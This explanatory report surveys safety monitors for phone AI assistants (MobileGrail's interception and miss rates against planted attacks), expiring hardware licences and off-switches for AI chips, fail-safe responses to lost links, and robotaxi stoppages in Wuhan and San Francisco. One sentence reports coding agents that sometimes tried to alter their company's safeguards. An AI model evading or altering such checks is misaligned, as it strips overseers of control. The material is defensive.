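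| MobileGrail, fastest phone version | 71.4% | 19.0% | 6.6% | 14.3% |

The training made a large difference. The original 2-billion-parameter model intercepted 64.5 percent of violations, but it also interrupted three-quarters of the harmless tasks, which made it unusable. MobileGrail intercepts more violations and interrupts far fewer harmless tasks.

MobileGrail still judges clearly worse than Gemini, its teacher. It let through 59 of the 290 violations, while Gemini let through 10, though the cloud models had the advantage of the long instructions. Gemini's role as teacher probably matters less for this comparison, because the recorded effects of the actions, not Gemini's opinion, determined which step caused the harm.

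A monitor's performance doesn't depend only on the size of its model. OS-Sentinel, an earlier monitor for phone assistants, intercepted 39.3 percent of violations using Kimi-K2.6, while the same model with Zhang and colleagues' instructions intercepted 87.2 percent. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because MobileVeto penalises flagging early signs of risk, which OS-Sentinel's designers built it to do.

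MobileGrail intercepted 76.0 percent of violations in apps absent from its training, about the same as the 76.7 percent it intercepted in familiar apps. But the same team built both groups of apps and generated the attacks on them in the same way. Real apps and attackers may differ more from those used in training.

Zhang and colleagues also ran MobileGrail alongside a working assistant on GhostEI-Bench, a set of 110 tasks in which other researchers had planted attacks in the phone's environment. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. When the monitor blocks an action, the assistant receives an explanation and can carry on with what the user wanted. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack as partial if the monitor stops it midway. Using a better assistant can also reduce successful attacks. With no monitor,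 OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna completed 67 tasks, and only 2 attacks fully succeeded.

### Why running locally saved so little time

The fastest phone version took 4.7 seconds per judgement, only slightly less than Gemini's 5.1. It was trained without reinforcement learning, gives only a one-sentence explanation, and stores each parameter in 4 bits to save memory and time. It intercepted 71.4 percent of violations, compared with 76.2 percent for a different version, although the two let through almost the same share.

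The phone's time runs from the arrival of the input to the last word of the output. On average, the model took 2.36 seconds to read its input and 2.39 seconds to write about 73 tokens. Processing the new screenshot presumably accounts for most of the remaining 0.3 seconds. Gemini's time includes network delay, which Zhang and colleagues don't report separately. They reached their test device through Qualcomm Device Cloud, a remote testing service, so the device's connection may have been better than that of a phone on a train.

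Running the monitor locally removes only the network delay. If sending a screenshot and receiving the answer took half a second, Gemini's servers would still account for about 4.6 of the 5.1 seconds. A phone avoids that half-second, but its processor is so much slower that even a small model takes almost as long on it as a large model does in a data centre.

Zhang and colleagues' first phone version took 9.3 seconds. Reusing screenshots that the model had already processed reduced this to 7.7 seconds, storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 brought it to 5.9, and the shorter explanations brought it to 4.7. An even smaller model, with 1.6 billion parameters, needed much less memory but took 5.6 seconds because it was slower to read the screens.

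A guardrail model can be much faster if it outputs a decision directly instead of generating text. The 322-million-parameter model in *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) does this in 22 milliseconds on average. It ran on a data-centre chip and judged text prompts rather than screens, so a phone wouldn't match that time. MobileGrail also can't simply stop generating text, because its notes are part of that text. In a separate experiment with training data from another teacher, removing the record of authorization reduced interception from 82.8 to 73.1 percent.

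If only the payment were held back, the assistant would not have to wait before every tap. The monitor would still have to update its notes at each step, so an assistant that works faster than the monitor would have to wait at the payment for the monitor to catch up.

### Other small guardrails

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) put guardrails around Qwen3-4B, a model a company could run on its own hardware, and tested them on 200 harmful and 200 harmless text prompts. With the guardrails, the system blocked 88.0 percent of the harmful prompts and allowed 89.5 percent of the harmless ones. Without them, the model refused 69.0 percent of the harmful prompts and allowed 98.5 percent of the harmless ones. As with MobileGrail, useful protection came with regular false alarms.

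In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had the input check record its rejections without blocking any requests. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5 to 54.0 percent, even though the check's results were the same.

*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) places its guardrail on roadside computers. Its safety classifier missed 2.0 percent of unsafe cases and raised a false alarm on 2.7 percent of safe ones, on the same data its developers used to set the threshold. The whole guardrail finished within 118 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. Large models on central servers took over four seconds, but that was the time they took to generate their own answers, so the difference doesn't show how much time the roadside location saved.

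Narrow training helps explain how a small model can score so well. Chen's model was right on 98.85 percent of 607 test prompts about law and compliance, the subject of its training. On a broader set of safety questions, its accuracy was only 56.81 percent, lower than before the specialised training. Mixing general material back into the training raised this to about 65 percent. A narrow monitor can work for a heating system or a road junction, but a phone assistant may have to handle any app and any kind of request.

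### What the miss rate means for payments

MobileGrail would let through about one violation in five (20.3 percent). Its interception rate of 76.2 percent excludes another 3.5 percent of cases, in which the model wrongly labelled the action safe but blocked it anyway, so the money would have stayed in the account.

This miss rate applies only when an assistant is already about to do something wrong. Suppose that, without a monitor, an assistant would send 1 in every 1,000 payments to the wrong person, and that the MobileVeto rates apply. Of the 1,000 misdirected payments in a million, MobileGrail would let about 203 through and Gemini about 34. MobileGrail would also interrupt roughly 157,000 legitimate payments, nearly 200 for every bad one it stopped, while Gemini would interrupt about 76,000. Everyday payments may cause fewer false alarms than MobileVeto's harmless tasks, which were designed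 to resemble the unsafe ones, but a user who is warned often will soon approve payments without reading the warnings.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 20.3 percent chance of getting past the monitor and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.797¹⁰, or about 90 percent. At Gemini's miss rate, the chance is about 29 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again on other phones.

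A guardrail model with this miss rate shouldn't be the only protection on a bank account. It works better behind a fixed rule that limits each transfer to 500 euros and the daily total to 1,000. The model may stop four out of five bad transfers within those limits, and if it misses all of them, the user loses at most 1,000 euros that day.

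## The case for remote permission with local enforcement

A rule stored on the phone, such as a limit of 500 euros per transfer, stays in force until somebody changes it. Suppose the company that runs the phone assistant discovers a flaw and wants to stop all transfers. If it sends out a new rule, a phone that doesn't receive the rule will keep following the old one. The third approach deals with this by giving the permission an end time. The company signs a statement such as "this phone may make transfers of up to 500 euros until 6 p.m." To stop the transfers, the company doesn't sign another statement, and the permission expires at six.

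Researchers have worked out this idea in most detail for the chips that train and run large AI models. In their proposals, the authority is usually a government or group of governments, the chips are in someone else's data centre, and the expiring permission is called a licence.

### Why a stop command may not be enough

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose pairing each AI chip with a second processor that can check and restrict what the chip computes. They argue that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch off such a chip remotely. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any shutdown command. Blocking a licence wouldn't keep the chip running, because it needs the licence to work.

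*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the extreme case of a shielded chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. No stop command can reach it, but its permission will still expire.

The premise that the owner controls what reaches the chip is plausible for a company or government with its own data centre, but false for a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, because the cloud company controls the machines and can suspend the account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, rates this kind of access control as deployable now. Such control has limited reach because some organisations keep chips on their own premises and a customer can move to a provider in another country.

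The argument also assumes that the owner wants to block the stop command. A robotaxi company that owns its cars has no reason to block its own orders, and a stop command that arrives in a second is far better than a permission that lapses in an hour. Expiry is still a useful backup, because a command may not reach a car in a tunnel or may reach software that has crashed. The AI system may also interfere even when its owner cooperates, as with the OpenAI coding agents that could sometimes try to alter the company's safeguards. A cooperative owner therefore does best to use both the stop command and expiry.

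Expiry works only if the device enforces it. An owner who can cut a cable may also be able to open the chip or replace its software, and a chip with a disabled countdown will keep running. Without protection against tampering, licensing only moves the weak point from the link to the device. Petrie and colleagues therefore want to seal both processors in an enclosure that wipes their secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

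"Only" is also a little strong, because a government can cut off a data centre's electricity or send inspectors without sending the chip a message. A licence is also just one way to make a device stop when it receives no message. In another scheme that Petrie and colleagues describe, a chip works normally only if it can confirm its location by exchanging messages with a trusted server, so whoever runs the server can restrict the chip by not answering. But it is still true that if the owner can block messages, the device has to stop when a message doesn't arrive.

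### How the device gets its permission

In Petrie's 2025 design, a small circuit on the chip handles the licence. The exchange has five steps:

1. The circuit generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip's owner passes this number to the authority.
2. The authority decides whether the chip may keep running. If so, it signs a licence for that nonce, using a private key that nobody else has.
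3. The owner brings the licence back to the chip. The circuit checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has built into the hardware. A public key can confirm a signature but can't create one.
4. If the signature is genuine and the nonce matches, the circuit adds a fixed amount to the chip's usage allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it authorizes.
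5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip that it controls until a new licence arrives.

The owner relays the messages in both directions but doesn't have to be trustworthy. If the owner changes the nonce, the licence that comes back is useless, and no licence comes back if the owner drops the messages. The chip needs no network connection. Petrie suggests that in an emergency somebody could carry the nonces and licences on a storage device.

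The nonce prevents the owner from saving Monday's licence and feeding it to the chip again on Tuesday. A repeat would work only if the circuit happened to generate the same number twice. With 128-bit numbers, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 1 in 10²⁵. (His assumptions of 1,000 circuits on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years, actually give 3.65 trillion licences, so the chance is ten times smaller still.)

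The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so the chip does not need a clock that is protected against an owner who sets it back. However, a chip that stays switched on but idle keeps its allowance, so a licence for "a day" of computing could last for weeks. That may be acceptable to a regulator who wants to limit how much computing goes into a new AI model, but it would not work well for a drone that must be grounded by nightfall.

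The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, which stops an owner from restoring an old allowance by restarting the chip. But after a power failure that also takes down the network, the chip stays off until somebody gets it a fresh licence, even if it had plenty of allowance left.

### Licences for existing chips

Petrie's 2025 design needs new chips, but *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version that a manufacturer could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls them. The paper calls this version offline licensing, a term from earlier work on the same idea.

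In the firmware version, each licence specifies one chip, a licence number and how many clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip records the highest licence number it has used and accepts only licences with higher numbers. It can therefore store several licences in advance and start the next one without contacting anybody.

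Saving licences in advance weakens the authority's power to stop a chip, because an owner with ten weekly licences can run it for ten weeks after the authority decides to end its use. Petrie's remedy is remote attestation, a signed report that proves which software the chip is running and, in this case, which licences it has used. The authority would ask for that proof before issuing more licences. Petrie suggests that chips with nowhere safe to record licence numbers send a request containing random data each time they start, much like the nonce in his later design.

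Space for the record is also limited. Petrie proposes storing it in fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused ones. If each licence uses one fuse and a chip has 100 to spare, each licence has to last about 18 days over a five-year life. A new chip could have more fuses, and Petrie estimates in a later paper that 2,000 would be enough for daily licences over five years.

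Researchers disagree about what should happen when a licence runs out. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip stops all computation. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, in which an expired chip falls to 1 percent of its computing performance. That would be enough for simple tasks and less disruptive for an owner whose renewal is merely late. But a very large owner would still have substantial computing power, since 100,000 expired chips would match the performance of 1,000 normal ones.

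Petrie and colleagues suggest a different fallback, a permanent set of basic rules that apply when no licence is valid. The rules could allow small groups of chips to run anything, or allow specific AI models that an authority has approved as safe. This would protect owners from an authority that withholds licences unfairly. But the authority couldn't reliably force owners to update the rules, so a loophole might stay open for as long as the chips last. The authority might also approve a model as safe and learn years later that it isn't.

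### Thousands of switches on one chip

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has to defeat only that check. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of separate checking circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Every block generates its own nonces, verifies its own licences and controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without. In the smallest example, a block sends a data packet left if the packet's address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

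If one part of the chip fails, the whole calculation comes out wrong. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Defenders in computer security usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that this design reverses those positions. The argument depends on the blocks failing independently, because a design flaw shared by all of them could let a single trick defeat them all.

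For that reason, Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on the same chip. One kind replaces the random nonce with a block number and a counter. Another uses no cryptography. The manufacturer gives each block of this second kind 10,000 secret bits and shares them with the authority, and the nonce specifies which 50 of them a licence must contain. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of these bits.

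Each block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Renewing the licences is more demanding. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would need 100 million signatures for each renewal. If licences were renewed daily, the authority would have to produce about 1,200 signatures every second, and the owner's systems would have to deliver each one to the right block.

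Every block also depends on the authority's private keys. A thief who copied them could license any chip. If someone destroyed every copy, no chip could get another licence, and all chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

### What exists so far

Some of the parts are already in use. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks its firmware before starting and blocks a return to older versions, which Petrie's firmware design needs. Engineers have also built signature-checking circuits compact enough for a security block. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues,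 2025) cites it as a precedent. The product shows that a manufacturer can sell chips whose functions depend on a licence, but it is much weaker evidence that a licence could restrain a government or a large company determined to run its chips without one.

The complete systems are still proposals. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year, with three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. Two years later, Ansari still classed both hardware-enforced licensing and embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms built into the chip, and that these would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. The lack of prototypes may be due as much to low demand as to technical difficulty,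 since few buyers would ask for a chip that someone else can turn off.

### How long a permission should last

A short permission lets the authority stop the device quickly, but makes ordinary network trouble more likely to stop a compliant device. Petrie suggests chip licences that last for days, to give the owner time to restore communication another way. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much each licence should allow.

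A simple calculation with invented figures, not taken from any of the proposals above, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each permission lasts *T* minutes by the clock, and the device fetches a new one every *r* minutes while the link works. If the authority decides to stop the device just after signing a permission, the device can run for at most another *T* minutes, whatever happens to the link, as long as nobody has stockpiled permissions or tampered with the device.

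Now suppose the link fails by accident. The device's latest permission is at most *r* minutes old, so at least *T* − *r* minutes remain. A shorter outage can't stop the device if it renews as soon as the link returns. Let the link fail λ times a year, and let the outages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of μ minutes, which means that most are short and longer ones are increasingly rare. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *T* − *r* minutes is exp(−(*T* − *r*)/μ), so:

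forced stops per year ≤ λ · exp(−(*T* − *r*)/μ)

The table assumes 50 outages a year, averaging 10 minutes each, and renewal every 5 minutes. The middle column shows how much an agent that acts every 2 seconds could still do after the authority decides to stop it.

| Permission length | Actions after a decision to stop, at most | Forced stops per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 450 | 18.4 |
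| 30 minutes | 900 | 4.1 |
| 45 minutes | 1,350 | 0.9 |
| 60 minutes | 1,800 | 0.2 |

Doubling the permission from 30 to 60 minutes doubles the time the device can run after a decision to stop, but cuts forced stops by a factor of 20. The last column slightly overstates forced stops because it is calculated as if every permission were 5 minutes old when the link fails. Averaging over the possible ages gives about 3.2 forced stops a year instead of 4.1 for a 30-minute permission.

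A designer can also start from an acceptable number of forced stops, *N*, and work out the permission length:

*T* = *r* + μ · ln(λ/*N*)

Limiting a single device to one forced stop a year requires a permission that lasts about 44 minutes, and limiting it to one every ten years requires about 67 minutes. A fleet of 3,000 devices with 60-minute permissions would still have up to about 600 forced stops a year.

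The result depends heavily on long outages, which are probably more common than an exponential distribution implies. If one of the 50 outages lasts a whole day because a storm brings down a mast, a 60-minute permission leads to about 1.2 forced stops a year instead of 0.2. An operator should use records of actual outages if it has them.

The formula fails when an adversary controls how long the outage lasts. Accidental outages end at times unrelated to *T*, so a longer permission makes forced stops much rarer. But someone who wants to stop the device can block the link until the permission runs out. Four such attacks a year cause four forced stops, whether the permission lasts 30 minutes or 60. A longer permission makes each attack take longer, which may expose the attacker or give the operator time to find another route, but it doesn't produce the exponential improvement shown in the table.

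Blocking the link doesn't help an adversary keep the device running, because the limit of *T* minutes applies with or without a connection. This is the main advantage over a stop command, which an adversary can block indefinitely.

Even a 15-minute permission is too long for some systems. The phone assistant in the bank-transfer example needs only seconds to send money to a stranger. Shortening the permission to a few seconds would turn it into remote approval of each action, with the same delays. It makes more sense to limit what the permission covers, for example to one payment of up to 50 euros to one account. The assistant could then do little damage even if the permission lasted all day.

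### The command-loss timer on spacecraft

Spacecraft also use a countdown like this, but to try to restore lost contact with Earth. NASA's *Onboard Systems*, an introduction to spacecraft engineering, describes a command-loss timer that resets to a fixed value, such as a week, whenever the spacecraft receives a command from Earth. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a sign that the receiver or a related part has failed, and switches to backup hardware.

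Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* lists other possible causes, including a broken antenna on the ground, a spacecraft pointing the wrong way, and a mistaken command that turned off the spacecraft's radio. Engineers normally make automatic fault responses stop after completing their steps, so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever. The command-loss response is the exception, and repeats until a command arrives.

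Spacecraft software is designed to treat a week of silence as a radio fault, while a licensed chip is designed to treat it as a refusal of permission. Both designs make sense given who might be causing the silence. Mission controllers have no reason to end a mission by ignoring the spacecraft, and a probe that shut down permanently after losing contact would end the mission over a fault it might have repaired. With an AI chip, the owner may be blocking messages, or an authority may have decided to withhold the licence.

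Any command resets the spacecraft's timer, even an order to switch off an instrument, so the timer measures contact rather than approval. A chip's licence is renewed only if the authority approves, so it can expire while the chip is still in contact with the authority.

A licensed device could still do what the spacecraft does and try other ways to restore contact. If its permission lasts 60 minutes and it normally renews every 5, it has 55 minutes after the first missed renewal to try a second mobile network or a satellite link before it has to stop. A backup route would help the authority as well as the owner, because permissions could be shorter and the authority could stop the device sooner. In the calculation above, if a backup route cut the mean outage from 10 minutes to 5, the permission length needed to limit forced stops to one a year would fall from 44 minutes to about 25.

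### Slow decisions and fast metering

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies expiring permissions to AI agents already in use, and splits the work into two loops that run at different speeds. The slow loop runs online once per period, and the designers can choose how long a period lasts. At the end of each period, a decision procedure determines whether the agent may continue and how much computing it may use. The result is a signed licence that specifies the AI model, its computing budget, the start and end of the period, and the rules that apply.

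The fast loop runs on the device and needs no connection. Each time the model produces an output, the hardware subtracts the computing used from the budget. It halts the agent as soon as the budget is used up or the period ends. Chandra and colleagues insist that nothing in this loop may depend on reaching the people who issue the licence. A network fault during the period therefore doesn't slow the agent, and stops it only if the fault still blocks renewal when the period ends.

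The decision procedure gives weight to the number of people who support or oppose the agent, so that one wealthy participant can't easily outweigh a group. Verified stakeholders pledge units of a special currency for or against the agent. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its pledges, so five supporters who pledge 4 units each have a strength of 100, while one opponent who pledges 36 has a strength of 36. The agent gets more computing power as its support grows, up to a limit that depends on safety tests and that support can't raise. Starting an agent requires a larger margin of support than keeping it running, so small changes in support don't switch it on and off.

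The budget has to be in a unit that hardware can count, such as tokens, running time or tool calls. The hardware can then prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the result did any harm. Chandra and colleagues leave that judgement to an audit or a court-like process outside the device, with a right of appeal.

The slow loop also limits the scheme to agents whose mistakes people can undo. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to lead to a pause and a review, not to act as an instant kill switch, and they exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from the scheme. They consider it a good fit for an agent that allocates capacity on a city's power grid, because the agent's effects are reversible and anyone can check whether the grid stayed up, but a bad fit for weapons and personal assistants.

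Chandra and colleagues write that there are now prototypes of the kind of licensing hardware they need, which is hard to reconcile with Ansari's ratings. Their own contribution is a mathematical model of how stakeholders would behave, which they haven't tested on a working device.

Even with perfect hardware, metering would do little to secure the bank transfer. Paying the friend and paying the stranger use almost the same amount of computing, so a budget that allows one will normally allow the other.

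## What the system should do when the link fails

A time-limited permission can expire before an outage ends, and a device that relies on live advice or approval has a problem as soon as the replies stop. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the device will do. Accidents such as a crashed server or a gap in mobile coverage are easier to plan for than attacks, because nobody is trying to exploit the device's response.

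### Four possible responses

The simplest response is to continue as normal, which is reasonable if the device can work safely without its monitor for a time. For example, a robotaxi that needs advice only in ambiguous situations loses nothing if the link fails in a tunnel where traffic is flowing. But the longer the outage lasts, the more likely the car is to meet a situation where it needs advice.

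The device can also continue with fewer permissions. A phone assistant could go on reading messages, comparing prices and drafting replies, but not send messages, make payments or delete anything until the monitor is available again. A robotaxi could finish its current trip and accept no new passengers. Somebody has to work out beforehand which actions are harmless without a monitor, and an enforcement point on the device has to block all others.

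A car can instead move to a minimal risk condition, usually by parking out of traffic. It has to find a gap, change lanes and recognise a suitable place to stop, using only its own sensors and software. If the fault has damaged those as well, stopping in the lane may be the least dangerous option.

The last option is to hand over to a person on the spot. This works well on a phone, which the user is already holding, but badly in a robotaxi, where the passenger may be in the back seat and may not know how to drive. Police officers and firefighters can sometimes move the car, and Waymo says in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. But they have to reach the car first, and they usually have more urgent work.

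Designers can combine these responses. A car might carry on for the first 30 seconds, since most interruptions are probably short. It might then stop accepting new trips, and after two minutes head for the nearest place to park. If the link returns on the way, the car can resume its trip.

### Whether stopping is safe

The best response depends mainly on what happens if the device simply stops.

| System | If it stops at once | Usually a better response |
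|---|---|---|
| Phone assistant | The task waits | Hold back payments, messages and deletions, and let the user take over |
| Car on an elevated road | It blocks a lane, and passengers can't safely get out | Drive to the next exit or wide shoulder and park |
| Aircraft | It falls, or hovers until the battery runs out | Fly a stored route to a landing place |
| Data-centre chip | The computation stops | Save the work, then halt when the permission runs out |

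For the phone assistant, the main danger is stopping halfway through a task. If it is changing a flight booking and loses its monitor after cancelling the old ticket but before buying the new one, stopping leaves the user with no ticket. The assistant should either check both steps with the monitor before starting, or tell the user at once that the job is half done.

For a car, the right response to a lost link depends on where the car is. Stopping beside the kerb in a quiet suburb is a minor nuisance, but stopping in the fast lane of an elevated road can cause a crash. A rule to stop when contact is lost is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where to stop.

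An aircraft has the fewest choices, because a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air and a drone with rotors can hover only until its battery runs out. Either kind needs a plan on board before take-off, such as climbing to a safe height and returning to its launch point, and enough charge to carry it out.

A chip can halt without directly hurting anyone, but halting disrupts the work that depends on it. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so one halted chip can hold up all the others. The owner then loses any progress made since the last saved copy. If the chip is running a hospital's software instead, the people who depend on that software suffer the consequences.

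The following example applies these considerations to a car, using invented numbers. Suppose each minute of driving without remote help carries 1 unit of risk, each minute stopped in a traffic lane carries 10, and each minute parked off the road carries 0.1. The outage lasts 20 minutes, and the nearest exit is 3 minutes away. Stopping in the lane for the whole outage adds up to 200 units of risk, and driving on adds up to 20. Driving to the exit and parking off the road for the other 17 minutes adds up to 4.7.

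The car can't predict that the outage will last 20 minutes, but it loses little by heading for the exit anyway. If the link returns after one minute, the car has spent that minute driving, as it normally would have.

The order changes if the same fault has affected the car's driving software. If each minute of driving carries 100 units of risk, driving to the exit adds 300 units before the car has parked, and stopping in the lane is the better choice. So a car should respond differently to losing contact with its advisers than to a fault in its driving software, and it has to be able to distinguish the two.

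### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has its largest fully driverless operation in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars there stopped in traffic and stayed there. According to a police notice reported in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), the cars began stopping at 20:57 on major roads and elevated expressways. The police reported no injuries and gave a system malfunction as the preliminary cause.

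The number of cars is slightly less certain. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard, cites a video in which a traffic police officer put it at 100 or more. It also cites local media reports that some passengers waited inside for nearly two hours. The officer said the doors would open, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

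Some passengers found it much harder to get help than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats one passenger's account of a car that hesitated as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message to stay belted in and wait about five minutes for staff, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, and left the car after the agent blamed a network fault. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger's emergency calls were repeatedly cut off, and the passenger had to call the company's hotline more than 20 times to reach anyone.

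The reports on the cause are much weaker than those on the stoppage. "System failure" could mean a crashed server, a bad software update, a broken connection or a fault in the cars. On 2 April, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that unnamed experts thought a break in the communication links had probably caused the stoppage.

By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the same Chinese news site, presented this as settled. It states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" and made them stop where they were, but it gives no source. The SOS agent's remark about a network fault is consistent with this explanation, but a customer service agent may have known very little in the middle of a mass breakdown.

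Wuhan's transport bureau announced on 2 April that it was investigating and would publish its findings. FintecDaily reported that, as of 5 September, Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. Lost contact with the cloud is a plausible explanation, but neither the company nor the authorities had publicly confirmed it by then.

A hundred cars stopping on the same evening suggests a shared fault rather than poor reception in individual cars. The passenger who got through on the SOS button was in a car that could still place a call, so a fault in Baidu's servers seems more likely than one in the mobile network. A faulty update sent to every car would also fit both facts.

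If the July explanation is right, the cars were fail-closed in a place where stopping was dangerous. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defended the stop as a deliberate safety measure. That defence has some merit, because a car whose systems may be unreliable shouldn't keep driving at speed. But according to both Internet Info Agency and the July commentary, other vehicles ran into the back of stationary robotaxis, and in the commentary's account police had to rescue passengers. If the cars had only lost their connection and could still detect their surroundings and steer, driving to an exit would probably have been safer.

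Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China stopped issuing new licences for "level four" vehicles, which need no human driver within set limits, and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. This also affected Baidu's competitors, although the cars that had stopped were Baidu's.

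The service returned to three districts in early August. FintecDaily reports that it mainly covers suburban roads and avoids the crowded centre. Baidu hasn't explained the choice, but a car that stops on a quiet suburban road blocks fewer people and is easier to leave.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they went through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at some junctions the software sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go.

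In January, Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator a timeline of the traffic signal failures. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers began to arrive late. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

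Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't report a failed connection. Requests reached the remote side faster than it could handle them, and for a car at a junction the effect was much the same as an outage. A heartbeat would not have detected this, because the messages were getting through.

Waymo usually describes remote assistance as a system in which the driving software often continues without waiting for a reply, but at these junctions the cars stayed stopped until somebody answered. In practice, the assistant was giving permission as well as advice, and a car without that permission failed closed, which meant staying stopped in traffic.

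Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, though in over 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. That agrees with Waymo's percentage, since 63 is just under 4 percent of 1,593. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably counted each stop as a separate car.

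At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services. SFCTA reports that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The blackout had overloaded both the hotline and the system the cars use to get human help.

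Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car behaved as Waymo had designed it to, but the design made each car send a request and wait, regardless of how many other cars were doing the same. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and is now adapting them to the size of its current fleet.

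### How a queue stops a fleet

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, but its representatives refused to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, and the company hasn't published how many requests it received during the blackout. Hypothetical rates can still show how the problem grows.

Suppose 70 assistants each handle one request a minute, or 4,200 an hour in total. If 800 cars each send 10 requests an hour, 8,000 arrive and the backlog grows by 3,800 every hour. Before the blackout, the same cars might have sent one request an hour each, leaving the assistants idle most of the time.

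A real backlog would eventually stop growing, because a car waiting at a junction can't reach the next one and send another request. The queue settles when about 380 of the 800 cars are stopped, either waiting or being helped, and 420 are driving. Those 420 cars each send a request every 6 minutes, which makes 70 a minute, the most the assistants can handle. The average car then waits nearly five and a half minutes for each answer.

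This would be hard to spot from the assistants' side, because they would be answering their maximum of 70 requests a minute and each answer would take no longer than usual. The trouble would show in the length of the queue and in the streets.

Answering 8,000 requests an hour would take 134 assistants, nearly twice the original 70, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Halving the requests to 5 an hour per car works about as well, because 70 assistants can just keep up with 4,000 an hour, though some cars would still wait when several requests came in together.

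Waymo chose to reduce the requests. Its January filing describes an internal alert, already in use, that warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as having lost power, which gives the cars information they didn't have in December. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dead signals.

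This lets the car, rather than a person, decide what to do at the junction, and the remote side only tells it that the power is out. One message can then replace thousands of individual answers. A car that misreads a dark junction no longer has a person checking its decision, but that check is of little use if it comes after the ambulance has been stuck for half an hour.

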